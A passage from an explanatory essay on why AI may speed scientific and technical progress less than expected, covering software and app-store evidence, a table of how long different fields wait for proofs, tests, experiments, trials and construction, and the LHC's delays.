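The fall from 17.3 to 1.3 probably exaggerates the bottleneck. AI tools may write longer code for the same task, and one release can contain more improvements than before. The elasticity also comes from the same pattern it is meant to explain, so it isn't independent evidence. But app store results also suggest a bottleneck. In four marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found more new apps but no increase in how much people used new apps in their first three months. The extra apps may have been poor, or users may have needed more time to find them. Even fully automated programming wouldn't give users more time to spend on apps.

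### How fields differ

These limits vary so much that a single figure for the effect of AI on "progress" means little.

| Field | What the work waits for | Rough length of a wait | What could shorten it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal mathematics | A program that checks the proof | Seconds to hours | Faster computers |
| Software | Tests, reviewers and users | Minutes for tests, days or longer for people | Automated review |
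| Laboratory biology | Cells and chemical reactions | Days to weeks | Simulation and fewer failed experiments |
| Medicine | Animals and patients | Months to years, sometimes decades | Stronger drugs and better trial rules |
| Large construction | Permits, materials and building work | Years | Robots, better planning and faster permits |

Mathematics comes closest to depending on thinking alone. Mathematicians can build on a proof as soon as they trust it, even though a prize committee may wait years to accept it. In software, most of the waiting is for human attention, and companies can choose to use less of it if they accept the risk. They have much less choice in medicine, because a large part of the delay is the time a disease or treatment takes to act.

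Waiting times can vary widely within a single field. A biologist who compares genomes on a computer can work almost as fast as the software runs, while a colleague who studies ageing in mice may wait two or three years for the animals to grow old. AI would probably draw research towards questions that can be answered on a computer, so a field could produce many more results without making much faster progress on the problems people most want it to solve.

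Kelly's collider shows how much of a delay can come from construction. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, approved the Large Hadron Collider in 1994, and the first beams circulated in September 2008. Nine days later a faulty electrical connection damaged the machine, and repairs took more than a year. Thousands of AI copies checking the designs and test records might have caught the fault, but they would still have needed people or robots to install more than a thousand large magnets in a 27-kilometre tunnel.
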